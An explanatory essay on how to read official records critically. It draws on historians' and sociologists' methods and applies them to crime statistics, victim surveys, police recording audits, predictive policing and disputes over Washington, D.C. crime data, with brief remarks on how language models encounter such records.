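# Teaching Language Models Source Criticism of Official Records

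## What source criticism asks of an official record

Source criticism is the practice of asking who made a document, when, how and why, in order to work out what it is evidence of. Historians formalised it in the nineteenth century, mostly for chronicles, charters and letters. It applies equally to official records, which are the entries, files and statistics that public bodies make in the course of their work, such as police crime logs, court files and registers of births. These records are often the best evidence of what happened, but the institutions that make them miss some things, sort what they notice into their own categories, and write down only part of it. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now read and summarise such records for many people, so they need some version of the historian's skill.

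In an invented example, an entry in a police log records an assault without injury on the pavement outside a bar at 23.40 on Friday 14 March. It lists the complainant as a man of 24 and the suspect as unknown. An officer typed in the entry at 06.15 the next morning, and a supervisor closed the case on Monday.

The entry could be evidence of the event, of the complaint, or of the office's work. It is excellent evidence of the office's work because it is part of that work. An officer picked this category from a menu, and a supervisor decided that nobody would look further. It is good evidence that the man complained, although he may have described a shove, a threat and a missing phone, and the officer recorded only the shove. It is weaker evidence of what happened on the pavement at 23.40, because the officer was not there and relied on the account of a man who had spent the evening in a bar.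 Most mistakes in reading official records come from unknowingly treating evidence of one of these things as evidence of another.

### The historians' procedure

In 1824 Leopold von Ranke published his first book, on the Latin and Germanic peoples between 1494 and 1514, along with a separate critical volume examining where the historians he had relied on got their information. Ranke showed that Francesco Guicciardini had taken long stretches of his history of Italy from other books, though readers had long trusted it as the work of a well-placed contemporary. A reader who counts Guicciardini and the writers he copied as separate witnesses counts the same testimony twice.

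Ernst Bernheim, who published a German handbook of historical method in 1889, divided sources into remains and reports. Remains are what an event or activity leaves behind directly, such as a tool, a building or a bill. Reports are accounts by someone who set out to tell what happened, so they have passed through a person's mind. The police entry is one of the remains of police work and also a second-hand report of a fight. For official records, the distinction is therefore more useful for classifying how a document is used than for classifying the document itself.

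Charles-Victor Langlois and Charles Seignobos turned these habits into a procedure in *Introduction to the Study of History* (1898). They start from the fact that the historian observes only a trace of an event and has to reason back through everything the writer did between the event and the written account. They liken the historian to a chemist who knows a series of experiments only from his laboratory boy's report. The historian begins with external criticism, which establishes the document's origin and date and whether the text is still what its author wrote. He then uses internal criticism to examine what the author meant, whether the author believed it, and whether he had good grounds for believing it.

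External criticism, which examines whether a text is sound, applies to modern databases as well as medieval manuscripts. A researcher who studies assaults usually works from a spreadsheet exported from a database that several people could edit, which is much like working from a copy of a copy. External criticism here includes checking whether the recorded category is the one the officer chose at 06.15 or one that a supervisor substituted on Monday.

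The book's most useful rule for official records is to break a document into its separate statements and test each one. In a deed of sale, that means testing the date, the place, the seller, the buyer, the object, the price and every condition. Langlois and Seignobos complain that readers like to sort whole authors into "the sheep on the right, the goats on the left" and then stop thinking. The modern equivalent is to give a source a single trust score and apply it to everything in it. They also warn against the word "authentic", because a document whose origin is certain may still have contents that are wrong.

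The details in the police entry come from very different sources. The time of typing comes from a computer clock. The man's age probably comes from an identity card, the time of the assault from his memory, and "without injury" from an officer's glance at him under a street lamp.

Langlois and Seignobos claim that most official documents were written by someone with a practical interest in deceiving, but they give no figures to support this. Their narrower observations have held up better. Someone who must write a document according to rule will record that everything was normal, even when the facts did not quite follow the rule. In the minutes of meetings, for example, the day, the hour and the list of those present are often slightly false, and a signature proves agreement rather than attendance. Strict rules of form tempt the writer to falsify minor details while leaving the main facts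 alone, so the parts of a record that look precise can be the least reliable. Langlois and Seignobos are equally wary of blank forms, which people fill in with guesses when the subject bores them, and of answers to questions, because the way a question is put influences the answer.

They also tell the critic to begin by doubting every statement. That rule alone would leave a historian with nothing, but they go on to list conditions that make lying or error unlikely. The fact may run against the writer's interest, be so large and public that a mistake is improbable, or be something the writer has no stake in and mentions in passing. Even if the man invented the assault, the entry is good evidence that the street had a bar and that this police force used a category called assault without injury.

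Marc Bloch, a French medievalist, treated incidental evidence as central in *The Historian's Craft*, which he wrote during the Second World War. He observed that historians had come to rely less on people who wrote to inform posterity and more on "witnesses in spite of themselves", whose papers served some business of their own. Historians have read inquisition registers in this way, to learn about village life that the inquisitors had no interest in describing. Bloch accepted that such papers could contain lies, but he thought those lies served a purpose of the time and were not designed to fool later historians.

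Put together, these writers give a short list of questions for any official record:

1. Is this what the recorder (the person or institution that made the record) originally wrote, or is it a copy, an extract or a revision?
2. Who wrote it, how long after the event, and on whose word?
3. What did its terms and categories mean in that office at that date?
4. What was the record for, and who might later check it?
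5. Which answers did the form, or the officer's question, make easy to give?
6. Taking each statement separately, could the recorder have known it, and did anyone gain from its being wrong?
7. Does another source agree that did not copy this one and could not have made the same mistake for the same reason?

### The recorder as the subject

Historians mostly treated the people who kept records as an obstacle to learning about events. In the 1960s, a few American sociologists studied the record keepers themselves.

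Robert Merton, a leading theorist of deviant behaviour, had objected that official statistics were poorly suited to sociological research because they contained layers of error and used categories made for other purposes. John Kitsuse and Aaron Cicourel answered in 1963 with "A Note on the Uses of Official Statistics". They argued that specific organisations compile official rates of deviance, and that a sociologist must explain the rates by what those organisations do. Officials decline to process some offenders they know to be guilty. They relabel offences and reduce sentences when the evidence is thin or when the parties have struck a deal. A set of course notes on the paper, *Kitsuse and Cicourel Official Statistics*, states the main distinction: the processes that produce a kind of behaviour may differ from those that produce its rate. If the rate measures how police and courts handle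 people, then the categories Merton found unsuitable become interesting in themselves, and the gap between reported and actual deviance is no longer a defect.

Officials can produce a misleading record without acting in bad faith. In *Social Production of Crime Statistics*, Brownstein (2000) examined how officials produced New York's crime figures in the early 1990s, focusing on routine decisions by staff who had no stake in what the figures showed. A critic who looks only for motives, as Langlois and Seignobos sometimes seem to, would miss these decisions.

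Harold Garfinkel came to the same problem by way of a research project that went wrong. His chapter, written in collaboration with Egon Bittner, appeared in English in 1967 and later in German as *„Gute“ organisatorische Gründe für „schlechte“ Krankenakten* (2000), that is, "good" organisational reasons for "bad" clinic records. The project was meant to find out how the psychiatric outpatient clinic at the University of California, Los Angeles chose which applicants to treat. Garfinkel's team expected that closely supervised coders could copy the answers out of the patients' files. After a first trial they raised the requirement to trained sociologists and let them draw inferences, and a good deal was still missing. These are some of the results for 661 cases:

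| Item sought in the file | Coders could read it directly | No information |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician at the intake interview | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Patient's sex | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| Patient's age | 91.2% | 5.5% |
| Nature of the complaint | 90.9% | 7.0% |
| Reason for not accepting the patient | 71.4% | 19.7% |
| Occupation | 39.0% | 55.6% |
| Education | 35.3% | 60.7% |
| Motivation for therapy | 28.4% | 32.0% |

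Coders inferred the rest with varying confidence. The team dropped income, birthplace and several other items because the files held so little information about them.

Some of the reasons concern the time and effort of collecting information. Staff can note a patient's sex at a glance but need an interview to get a job history, and they see little point in collecting facts for purposes that nobody can yet name. Other reasons lie in the forms. A conscientious clinician may know that either answer to a yes-or-no question distorts the case, but give one anyway to be helpful. The terms on a form can also change meaning when the clinic changes its procedures, even if the wording stays the same.

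Garfinkel doubted that more money or stricter managers would fix this, because he thought the files served a different purpose. They were hopeless for what he called an actuarial reading, in which someone reads a file as a stranger would read a ledger of instalment payments, working out from standard entries exactly where things stand. They made sense on what he called a contractual reading, as material a clinician could use to show, if anyone ever asked, that the clinic had dealt with the patient properly. The table fits this idea fairly well, since the name of the responsible clinician is almost never missing, although in half the cases the files did not show who was in charge of the intake conference.

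These percentages come from one clinic sixty years ago and will not carry over to a police station, but the mechanism plausibly will. An officer may write "no visible injury, declined medical help" to describe the man or to guard against a later accusation that the officer should have called an ambulance, and the wording would be the same.

### The strong and the moderate reading

On the strong reading of this work, a record is evidence only about its recorder. The reference entry *ethnostatistics* describes a programme of this kind, in which researchers study statistics as a topic instead of using them as a resource. It cites Jack Douglas, who in 1967 proposed treating Émile Durkheim's suicide figures as the thing to be explained. In *Records as Phenomena*, a study of medical records, Raffel argues that the ordinary idea of a fact assumes a one-way relation in which the event produces the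 record and the recorder adds nothing. Historians and sociologists who accept that records may be false still make this assumption.

"Assault" is a legal category. Until someone applies it, there are only physical acts, such as blows and shoves, and people's opinions about them. No one can check a record against the event itself, because the event is over and only other records and people's memories remain.

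But the strong reading is hard to square with its own evidence, because the office's work is also a past event. Anyone who concludes from a file that a clerk relabelled an offence has inferred a past event from a document, which is not allowed on the strong reading. Kitsuse and Cicourel did not go that far. According to the course notes, they kept the question of how social conditions generate the acts themselves.

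The moderate reading holds that a record is evidence about both the event and the recorder. Wheeler (1967), in *Criminal Statistics*, argues that a crime rate depends on offenders, citizens and police, so a researcher needs data on all three. Thomas (1996), in *Statistics as Organizational Products*, uses a phrase close to Bloch's, writing that the categories of a statistical system give "unwitting testimony" about the assumptions and motives behind it. Both positions are compatible with continuing to count crimes.

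The moderate reading permits inference about events because recorders, for all their habits, write different things when different things happen. A small calculation makes this exact. Suppose (the figures are invented) that ticking "injury" obliges an officer to fill in a second form. Officers at this station tick it for 60 of every 100 injured complainants, and by mistake for 5 of every 100 uninjured ones. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives:

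odds of injury after reading the entry = odds before × P(entry if injured) / P(entry if not injured)

An entry of "injury" multiplies the odds of injury by 60/5, or 12, while an entry of "without injury" multiplies the odds of *no* injury by only 95/40, or about 2.4. A reader who began at even odds should be 92% sure of an injury in the first case and 70% sure of no injury in the second. A single trust score for the recorder, or for that box on the form, could not express this difference.

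The pair of rates, 60 and 5, is an error model, meaning how likely each possible entry is given each possible truth. The strong reading implies that the two rates are always equal, so that no entry ever changes the odds. That will be true of some boxes, such as one that everybody leaves at its default setting, and a careful analyst looks out for them. But it is very hard to believe that it is true of official records in general.

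The moderate reading requires someone to know the error model, or at least its rough shape. To know that, they must understand the recording practice, meaning the rules, habits, tools and incentives that determine what the recorder writes down and how. When the practice changes, so does the error model, and recorded assaults can rise in a year when actual assaults did not.

### How a language model meets a record

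A language model is a program that learns to predict the next piece of text from a very large body of writing, and its developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. It first encounters official records in that body of writing, often at second hand. For example, a newspaper article may quote a crime figure without the definition behind it, and forty other articles may repeat the figure. Training combines all this text into the model's internal numbers, so the model usually cannot trace a claim to a particular document. Ranke's question of where a writer got the information is hard to answer when the source can no longer be identified.

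Many systems also search for documents when a user asks something, and add the passages they find to the model's input before it answers. The model then has the wording to examine, but the date, the issuing office and the notes on method may be missing if the search tool has cut the passage out of a longer report.

A user may also hand over the records themselves, such as a case file or ten thousand rows of a police log, and ask what happened. The model can go through every entry more thoroughly than most people would. But it lacks the knowledge that Garfinkel found in competent readers of clinic files, who knew the people who wrote the files, the people the files were about, and how the clinic worked. A model may have learned a good deal about how police forces record assaults but have no information about the station that kept this log. It can ask the user about the station or state what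 it is assuming.

In research on language models, a knowledge conflict is a case where the texts given to a model contradict each other or contradict what it learned in training, as when a hospital note describes a broken jaw and the police entry reads "without injury". Calibration is agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often its statements are true, so about 70% of the statements it puts at 70% should be true. Calibration is hard to test against official records because the records themselves may be wrong. In the invented police station, a model that answers "70% likely that he was uninjured" is right, but a tester who takes the log for the truth would mark that answer as underconfident and give a better score to a model that was certain.

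## How reporting and recording shape crime figures

A crime rate is compiled from thousands of police entries, so weaknesses in those entries affect the rate. It also leaves out every event that the police never recorded. Criminologists call the number of these missing events the dark figure.

For an event to reach the statistics, someone has to bring it to the notice of the police, and the police have to enter it as a crime. The reporting rate is the share of events that someone brings to police notice. The recording rate is the share of those reports that the police enter. Together they give the count:

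recorded crimes = events × reporting rate × recording rate

Suppose a city has 10,000 burglaries in a year. Victims report half of them and the police record 80% of the reports, so 4,000 burglaries appear in the statistics. The next year there are 9,000 burglaries. Insurers have started asking for a crime number, so victims report 60%, and a stricter supervisor gets the police to record 90% of the reports.

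| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burglaries | 10,000 | 9,000 | −10% |
| Reporting rate | 50% | 60% | × 1.2 |
| Recording rate | 80% | 90% | × 1.125 |
| Recorded burglaries | 4,000 | 4,860 | +21.5% |
| Dark figure | 6,000 | 4,140 | −31% |

Recorded burglary would rise by 21.5% in a year when burglary fell by 10% if the share of burglaries reported to police rose by 20% and the share of those reports that police recorded rose by 12.5% (0.9 × 1.2 × 1.125 = 1.215). A police chief should want both of these increases.

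Nobody could tell from the counts alone whether burglary went up. The figure of 4,860 fits equally well with 9,000 burglaries under the new habits, 12,150 under the old habits, or 5,400 if every victim reports. A longer series would not help, because each extra year adds one count and three unknowns, and neither would a bigger city. A language model that has read every line of the log still needs information from outside it to answer the question, as does a person who has read only the total.

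The formula leaves out false reports and double entries, and it assumes that the counting rules stay the same and that nobody manipulates the figures. It also suits burglary better than drug possession, which usually has no victim to call the police. Police find most possession offences by searching people, so the recorded count rises and falls with the number of searches.

### Asking the victims

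The obvious way to find the reporting rate is to ask people what happened to them and whether the police heard about it. The United States has done this since the early 1970s through the National Crime Victimization Survey, which in a typical year interviews about 240,000 people aged 12 or older. Interviewers ask about the previous six months, so the same answers yield an estimate of the number of crimes and of the share that reached the police. Tapp and Coen (2025), in *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, give these reporting rates:

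| Offence | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle theft | 72% | 75% |
| Aggravated assault | 57% | 69% |
| Robbery | 42% | 73% |
| Burglary | 42% | 41% |
| Simple assault | 41% | 40% |
| Other household theft | 25% | 25% |
| Rape or sexual assault | 46% | 24% |

Victims report some offences to police more often than others, which distorts the mix of crime in police files as well as the total. By the survey's 2024 estimates, Americans suffered about thirteen other household thefts for every stolen vehicle. Among the thefts they reported to police, the ratio was about four to one.

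The changes between the two years are harder to believe. Within twelve months, robbery victims seem to have become much more willing to call the police, and sexual assault victims much less willing. Tapp and Coen mark both changes as statistically significant. But the 2024 figures come from only half of that year's sample, because the Bureau of Justice Statistics, which runs the survey, gave the other half a new questionnaire. Few of the people in the half it used had been robbed. In *Deciphering The 2024 National Crime Victimization Survey*, the crime analyst Asher says the smaller sample is the most likely reason for a similar jump in the reporting of serious violence as a whole.

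A rough check supports him. Multiplying the estimated number of robberies by the reporting rate gives about 310,000 reported robberies in 2023 and 471,000 in 2024, an increase of about half. The FBI, which collects counts from police forces, reported that robbery fell by about 9% in 2024. Both could be right only if the recording rate had dropped by 40%, and there is no sign that it did. An analyst who used the 2024 reporting rate in the formula without adjustment would introduce a larger error than the one being corrected.

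The Office for National Statistics runs a similar survey in England and Wales, where reporting rates also vary widely between offences. In recent years fewer than one fraud in seven reached the police or the national fraud reporting centre. Among women who had suffered rape or assault by penetration since the age of 16, fewer than one in six had told the police, according to figures for the year to March 2020.

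Survey figures also depend on the questions. The two American questionnaires ran in 2024 on random halves of one sample, so the two groups should have experienced about the same amount of crime. *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reports 23.3 violent victimizations per 1,000 people from the old version and 28.7 from the new one, a difference of about 1.5 million violent crimes. Estimated property crime was also higher in the new version, at 138.0 per 1,000 households compared with 97.6, though part of that gap exists only because the new total includes vandalism. Truman and Tapp warn against comparing results across the two versions. A reader who compares the old version's figure for 2023 with the new version's figure for 2025 will see a large rise in crime that results from the change in questionnaire.

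The National Crime Victimization Survey leaves out some victims who can appear in the FBI's figures. Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, lists children under 12, people in prisons and nursing homes, homeless people and tourists. The survey also cannot cover murder because, as Asher (2026) notes in *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out*, the victims cannot be interviewed. In 2025, only 53% of eligible households completed interviews. Statisticians reweight the answers to match the population, but that helps only if the households that took part experienced crime at about the same rate as comparable households that did not. Even in a household that takes part, a victim may well say that nothing happened if the attacker is in the next room.

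These weaknesses matter when the survey and the police count appear to disagree. In the survey, violent crimes other than simple assault fell by about 24% from 2024 to 2025. The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* reports a 9.3% fall in violent crime. Taken at face value, the two figures imply that the share of serious violence reaching police records grew by almost a fifth. But given the survey's standard errors, the fall it measured could be anywhere from about 1% to 46%, so the apparent disagreement may be due to sampling error.

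### Auditing the police

A victim can say whether the police heard about a crime but usually not whether an officer recorded it, so finding the recording rate requires going back to the original reports.

Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary checked how completely police in England and Wales recorded reported crimes, and published the results in 2014 as *Crime-recording: making the victim count*. Inspectors sampled calls and other reports from the public, decided whether each one described a crime under the national rules, and then looked for the matching crime record. They found no record for 19% of the crimes, which implied that more than 800,000 a year were missing. The unrecorded share was 11% for burglary, 14% for robbery, 26% for sexual offences and 33% for violence against the person. The inspectors also re-examined 3,246 decisions to cancel recorded crimes and judged 664 of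 them wrong, including more than 200 in rape cases.

Police recording improved under this scrutiny. The regulator for official statistics noted in 2024 that the inspectorate's estimate of the overall recording rate had risen from 80.5% to 92.4%. That change would raise recorded crime by 15% even if the actual amount of crime stayed the same.

Better recording cannot fully explain the rise in recorded violence in England and Wales. The count more than doubled between the year to March 2014 and the year to March 2020, while the household survey showed no rise. Raising the recording rate from 67% to 100% would multiply the count by about 1.5 at most, so other changes must have contributed, such as new offences in the category and more reporting.

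An audit can only check reports that left a trace, such as a recorded call or an incident log. If a man tells a constable in the street that someone has hit him and the constable writes nothing down, the inspectors have nothing to find, so the true recording rate is probably somewhat lower than the audited one. The audit also depends on how the inspectors interpret each report, and it doesn't cover victims who never came forward.

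### Estimating what nobody measured

Often there is no local survey or audit. Statisticians can still estimate the missing rates, but they have to use assumptions in place of measurements.

American colleges must publish the number of sexual assaults reported on their campuses each year. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) analysed these counts for 1,973 institutions from 2014 to 2019. Reports grew by nearly 50% between 2014 and 2018, while student numbers barely changed. The increase could mean that more assaults took place or that more students were willing to report them.

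Their model follows the chain in the formula but uses a single rate for everything between the assault and the published count. A school's number of assaults varies by chance around an expected value, λ, following a Poisson distribution. Each assault is reported with probability p, independently of the others, so the number of reports is also Poisson, with an expected value of λ × p. Because the distribution of reports depends only on this product, 40 expected assaults with a 10% reporting rate give the same distribution of reports as 10 with a 40% rate. Bradshaw and Blei confirm this on simulated data. As they add observations, the estimate of the product becomes arbitrarily precise, but the uncertainty about p levels off above zero.

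The analysis separates the assault rate from the reporting rate by using priors, which are ranges of plausible values set before looking at the campus data, based here on the national victim survey. The prior for assaults centres on 4.1 per 1,000 people a year. The prior for the reporting rate centres on 22%, with half of its weight between 10% and 43%. School characteristics, such as size and the share of students on need-based grants, help explain differences between campuses.

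The results suggest that assaults stayed fairly level, at 2.6 to 2.8 per 1,000 students, while the reporting rate rose from 17.3% in 2014 to 24.2% in 2018. Reporting rates vary widely between schools. Randolph College had 4 reports in 2019 and the University of South Carolina's Columbia campus had 5, but their estimated reporting rates were 53% and 14%. If the number of assaults stayed the same, the chance of more reports the following year would be 13% at Randolph and 42% at Columbia. The same rise in reports should therefore cause more concern at Randolph.

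How much to trust the national finding depends on the model's priors. Bradshaw and Blei reran the analysis with reporting rates as much as 75% below the survey's figure. The estimated number of assaults changed a lot, but more reporting remained the likelier explanation of the trend. The assumption that a school's reporting rate varies much more from year to year than its assault rate seems at least as important (the spreads are 0.5 and 0.1, on roughly comparable logarithmic scales). It means the model will tend to attribute a jump in reports to increased reporting rather than more assaults. The national survey itself shows sexual assault among people aged 18 to 20 rising from 3.2 per 1,000 in 2015 to 10.1 in 2018, though the samples are small. It is plausible that reporting improved, but the campus counts are weaker evidence for this than a quick reading suggests.

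It also matters whether reports are independent of one another. In 2017 the University of Nebraska-Lincoln received 119 reports, 104 of which concerned the same victim and the same perpetrator. Bradshaw and Blei counted those 104 as one. In their simulations, the model overestimates the number of assaults when decisions to report at a school are correlated.

In *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing*, Wu, Jiang and Xie (2025) try to estimate true crime counts without survey priors. They assume that reporting behaves similarly in neighbouring or similar places, and that measured features of a place predict its true count. They prove that, under certain conditions, their method recovers the true counts and the reporting rates exactly. One condition is that the equation for the true counts contains no free constant. With such a constant, doubling every true count and halving every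 reporting rate would fit the data equally well. So the method may be good at showing where reporting is relatively weak, but the overall size of the dark figure comes from the form of the equation.

### Swedish hate crimes

A correction to crime figures is better supported when someone can reread a sample of the original reports. Swedish hate-crime statistics show how much this can achieve, and why the recorder's labels are not enough.

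When a Swedish officer writes up a crime, the software prompts the officer to indicate whether there may be a hate motive. In 2022 officers flagged 4,788 of about 1.46 million reports. Experts at the National Council for Crime Prevention read the flagged reports and confirmed 2,695 hate crimes. Their review removes false alarms, but nobody reads the unflagged reports, so any error in the total is an undercount. Reading a random sample of the unflagged reports would be impractical because only about 0.4% of all reports describe hate crimes, so 200 random reports would contain perhaps one.

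Waldetoft, Torgander and Magnusson (2025), in *Prediction-powered estimators for finite population statistics in highly imbalanced textual data*, got round this with a text classifier, a Swedish version of the language model BERT. They trained it on reports that the council's experts had labelled in earlier years and had it score every report from 2022. They then drew 200 reports at random, with each report's chance of selection proportional to its score, and one of them read the 200. The estimate weights every hate crime found by how unlikely it was to come up:

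estimated total = average over all draws of (1 if a hate crime, 0 if not) / (chance of drawing that report)

Dividing by the chance of selection corrects for some hate crimes being more likely to be drawn than others. One that the classifier scored low rarely enters the sample, but when it does, it stands for many others. If there were 6,000 hate crimes and the classifier were perfect, each would have a 1 in 6,000 chance of selection on every draw, and every draw would give an estimate of exactly 6,000. With a poor classifier, the estimate is less precise but still correct on average.

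The estimate for 2022 was 6,051 hate crimes, with a 95% interval from 4,955 to 7,147. This implies that officers had not flagged between 2,260 and 4,452 of them. A simple random sample would have needed about 28,000 reports for the same precision.

These numbers give an error model for the officers' flags. Officers flagged about 45% of the hate crimes and about 0.14% of everything else. A flag therefore multiplies the odds that a report describes a hate crime by roughly 310, raising the probability from 0.4% to 56%. The absence of a flag only lowers it to 0.2%, which still leaves more than 3,000 hate crimes among the nearly 1.5 million unflagged reports, which nobody reads.

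Other figures from the same study are reason for some caution about the estimate of 6,051. The classifier picked out 4,964 reports that officers had not flagged, and about half of a sample of 200 of them were hate crimes. Adding half of the 4,964 to the confirmed cases gives about 5,150. A different sampling design gave 4,618, with an error that Waldetoft and colleagues consider too small, and a variant of that design gave 6,193 with a very large error. The person who read the 200 reports was not one of the council's experts, and a slightly more generous reader would raise the total. The finding that officers miss a large share of hate crimes still holds, but the exact share is uncertain. All these figures are based on reports, so they exclude victims who never went to the police.

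### Learning from recorded crime as if it were crime

Police forces use recorded crime to decide where to send officers. Hot-spot policing concentrates patrols on small areas with many recorded incidents. *Permanent and transitory crime risk in variable-density hot spot analysis* (Moews, 2025) cites a 2018 review reporting that 90.8% of US police departments had adopted this approach. Predictive policing adds a program that learns from past records to forecast where the next crimes will be. If the program treats records as crimes, it learns the combined effect of all three terms of the formula and cannot separate them.

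Suppose two districts each have 100 assaults, and the police record 60 in the first and 30 in the second. A program that predicts the records perfectly will recommend twice as many patrols for the first district. Victims in the second, who may have stopped calling because the police didn't come, will get even less attention.

In the best-known early study, *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac ran a published predictive-policing algorithm on police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They compared its predictions with a map of likely drug use built from a national health survey. Drug use appeared to be spread fairly evenly across the city, but police records clustered in a few mostly non-white and poorer areas. The algorithm would have sent officers back to those areas, targeting Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

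In 2018 Danielle Ensign and colleagues showed mathematically how such a gap can grow. In their model, officers go to each district in proportion to its past recorded crime and add the crimes they discover there to the data. A district with only slightly more crime than its neighbour eventually gets almost all the patrols. Crimes that residents report slow this down but do not stop it. Ensign and colleagues propose giving less weight to discovered crimes in places where officers go more often.

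Drug crime is close to the worst case because officers generate so much of the data. A field trial in Los Angeles used predictions for burglary and vehicle crime, which victims mostly report. Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues analysed it in 2018 and found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when officers followed the algorithm and days when they followed human analysts. This is evidence against the idea that the software worsened racial disparities in arrests, but it does not show that patrols went to the right places, because the analysts also worked from recorded crime.

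More recent systems try to include the reporting rate in the model. Wu and Frias-Martinez (2024), in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction*, trained a neural network with two branches on 2020 data from Baltimore, Minneapolis, Austin and Chicago. One branch estimates the true number of crimes in a neighbourhood from past crimes and people's movements. The other estimates the reporting rate from social conditions such as poverty and unemployment. In training, the network multiplies the two estimates and compares the product with the recorded count. The forecast uses only the estimate of true crime.

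They measured fairness in several ways for several racial and ethnic groups in each city. Adding the reporting branch to the network narrowed the gaps between white residents and other groups in 69% of the comparisons for property crime and 85% for violent crime, but accuracy mostly fell. The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed hot spots, fell from 0.543 to 0.444 for property-crime predictions in Minneapolis and stayed at 0.362 in Chicago.

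There is reason to doubt that the network has separated crime from reporting. It estimates true crime from "past crimes" that are also recorded crimes, so those figures already reflect the reporting rate. And if people in poorer and minority neighbourhoods report less, correcting for under-reporting should raise the predicted crime there. Instead, the network placed fewer Black residents in predicted hot spots, which is a favourable result on the fairness measures.

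The accuracy scores cannot settle the matter, as Wu and Frias-Martinez recognise, because predictions can be scored only against recorded crimes. If the network correctly predicts a burglary that nobody reports, the prediction counts as a false alarm. A victim survey in a sample of those neighbourhoods could show whether the network was right, but it would need far more interviews per neighbourhood than national surveys include.

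## Definitions, errors and manipulation in police statistics

After a victim reports a crime and an officer records it, someone still has to classify it. In Washington, D.C., the classification also determines whether the crime appears in the police department's daily public figures, which cover only nine serious offences.

Those figures became the subject of a national argument in August 2025, when President Trump declared a crime emergency in the city, took control of its Metropolitan Police Department for a month and sent in the National Guard. City officials replied that crime was already falling. *Assessing Claims About the Reliability of D.C. Crime Data* (2025), by fact-checkers at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, recounts that the administration accused the police of "cooking the books". Over the following year, congressional staff of both parties, federal prosecutors, the police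 department and the city's inspector general investigated.

A crime figure can mislead because it measures something other than what the reader assumes, it contains mistakes, or someone altered it, and each explanation needs its own evidence.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Different definitions | Someone applies both sets of rules to the same list of cases and arrives at both totals |
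| Mistakes | An outsider rereads a random sample of reports, without seeing the original category, and finds wrong categories in both directions |
| Manipulation | Wrong categories mostly lower the published count, they come from people who gain by that, and messages, edit logs or testimony show that those people knew |

The evidence is rarely this clear. A confusing menu can cause honest mistakes that skew in one direction. Categories also change for good reasons, such as when a street camera shows that a robbery did not happen as the victim described. So a change that lowers the count is a reason to look further, but it is not by itself a sign of cheating.

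### Two homicide counts for one year

Washington, D.C.'s public database, Crime Cards, showed 126 homicides for 2025, while the FBI's system showed 116. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General says each number is correct under its own method (*The Metropolitan Police Department's Crime Data Reporting Processes and Data Reliability Controls*, 2026).

The FBI's National Incident-Based Reporting System replaced an older system of summary totals in 2021, and the Washington police switched to it that August. It differs from Crime Cards in its counting rules, which determine what counts as one case and which category and date the case is assigned. The last column of the table gives the expected effect of each difference on the homicide count.

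| Rule | City's public figures | FBI's system | Expected effect on the FBI's homicide count, compared with the city's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offence definitions | D.C. Code, the city's criminal law | FBI's own | Could go either way |
| Unit | One per incident | One per victim | Higher |
| Several offences in one incident | Most serious only | Up to ten | None, since homicide is the most serious |
| Agencies | Metropolitan Police only | Also transit police and others | Higher |
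| Date | When police filed the report | When the crime occurred | Could go either way |

If the city applies its incident rule to homicide, a double murder counts as one in its total and two in the FBI's. A killing recorded only by the transit police adds one to the FBI's total and nothing to the city's. These two differences should make the FBI's total larger, but it is smaller by ten. Definitions and dates must therefore together lower the FBI's total by at least ten, unless something not on the list contributes, such as cases that reached the FBI late.

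Dates could plausibly explain much of the gap. If a medical examiner ruled in 2025 that a death from the previous autumn was a homicide, the city could count it in 2025 and the FBI in 2024. Definitions could also contribute if the D.C. Code covers some killings that the FBI's definition leaves out. The inspectors list the differences but do not say how much of the gap each one explains. They also state that both totals are right, which is likely, but they do not demonstrate it. Someone with access to both lists could quickly match the 126 cases one by one.

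There is at least no sign of concealment here, because the higher number is the one the city publishes itself.

For other offences, the rules mostly raise the FBI's count. An assault with pepper spray may be a simple assault under the D.C. Code, which keeps it out of the public figures, but the FBI requires police to class it as aggravated. If a gunman threatens four people in a shop, the city counts one incident and the FBI counts four victims. The city's total will therefore seem to be missing assaults when compared with the FBI's, even if every officer in Washington is honest and careful.

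### The July 2026 inspection

Mayor Muriel Bowser asked for the inspection in December 2025, after the first accusations from Congress and federal prosecutors. The D.C. Office of the Inspector General examined whether the police department had safeguards to keep its crime data accurate, and chose not to repeat those investigations. The inspectors read policies and records from 2015 to 2025, held 30 voluntary interviews, and analysed a sample of incident reports. They also rode along with patrol officers, in all seven police districts according to the report's summary but in "several" according to its methods section.

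Until about 2013 the department had a Staff Review Unit, made up of civilians and officers on limited duty who did not answer to patrol commanders. They compared the story in each report with the category assigned to it, sent faulty reports back, and made the final decision in disputes. The department disbanded the unit while changing its records software and never replaced it, though the written orders describing the unit's duties stayed in force. Busy supervisors in the same district took over the checking.

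The current software, Mark43, let authorised users change the offence category of an approved report without a second approval and without anyone telling the officer who wrote it. Mark43 logged these edits, but nobody was assigned to read the log. The department also had no document setting out which jobs needed which permissions. The log is the most valuable source for a critic checking whether an entry still reads as its author wrote it.

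In August 2025, for example, a police supervisor who thought three calls concerned the same event told a dispatcher to put them under one complaint number. The dispatcher questioned this, and the department found that the calls were about three separate burglaries close together. The mistake would have lowered the count by two. Staff called such cases uncommon.

The inspectors examined 107 reports that supervisors had rejected between 2021 and 2025. Supervisors rejected 66 of them (62%) because the narrative was blank or thin or other information was missing, and they gave no explanation for rejecting 13. Because the sample includes only rejected reports, it cannot show how many faulty reports supervisors missed, or how many had the wrong category.

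The inspectors say their work was not meant to settle what happened in particular incidents or to "assess the reliability of data previously reported" by the police. Weak safeguards make both mistakes and tampering more likely and harder to detect, but they do not show how much of either occurred or whether it raised or lowered the figures. The review unit closed around 2013, so its absence cannot by itself explain why recorded crime fell after 2023. People would also have had to change how they used the opportunity its closure created.

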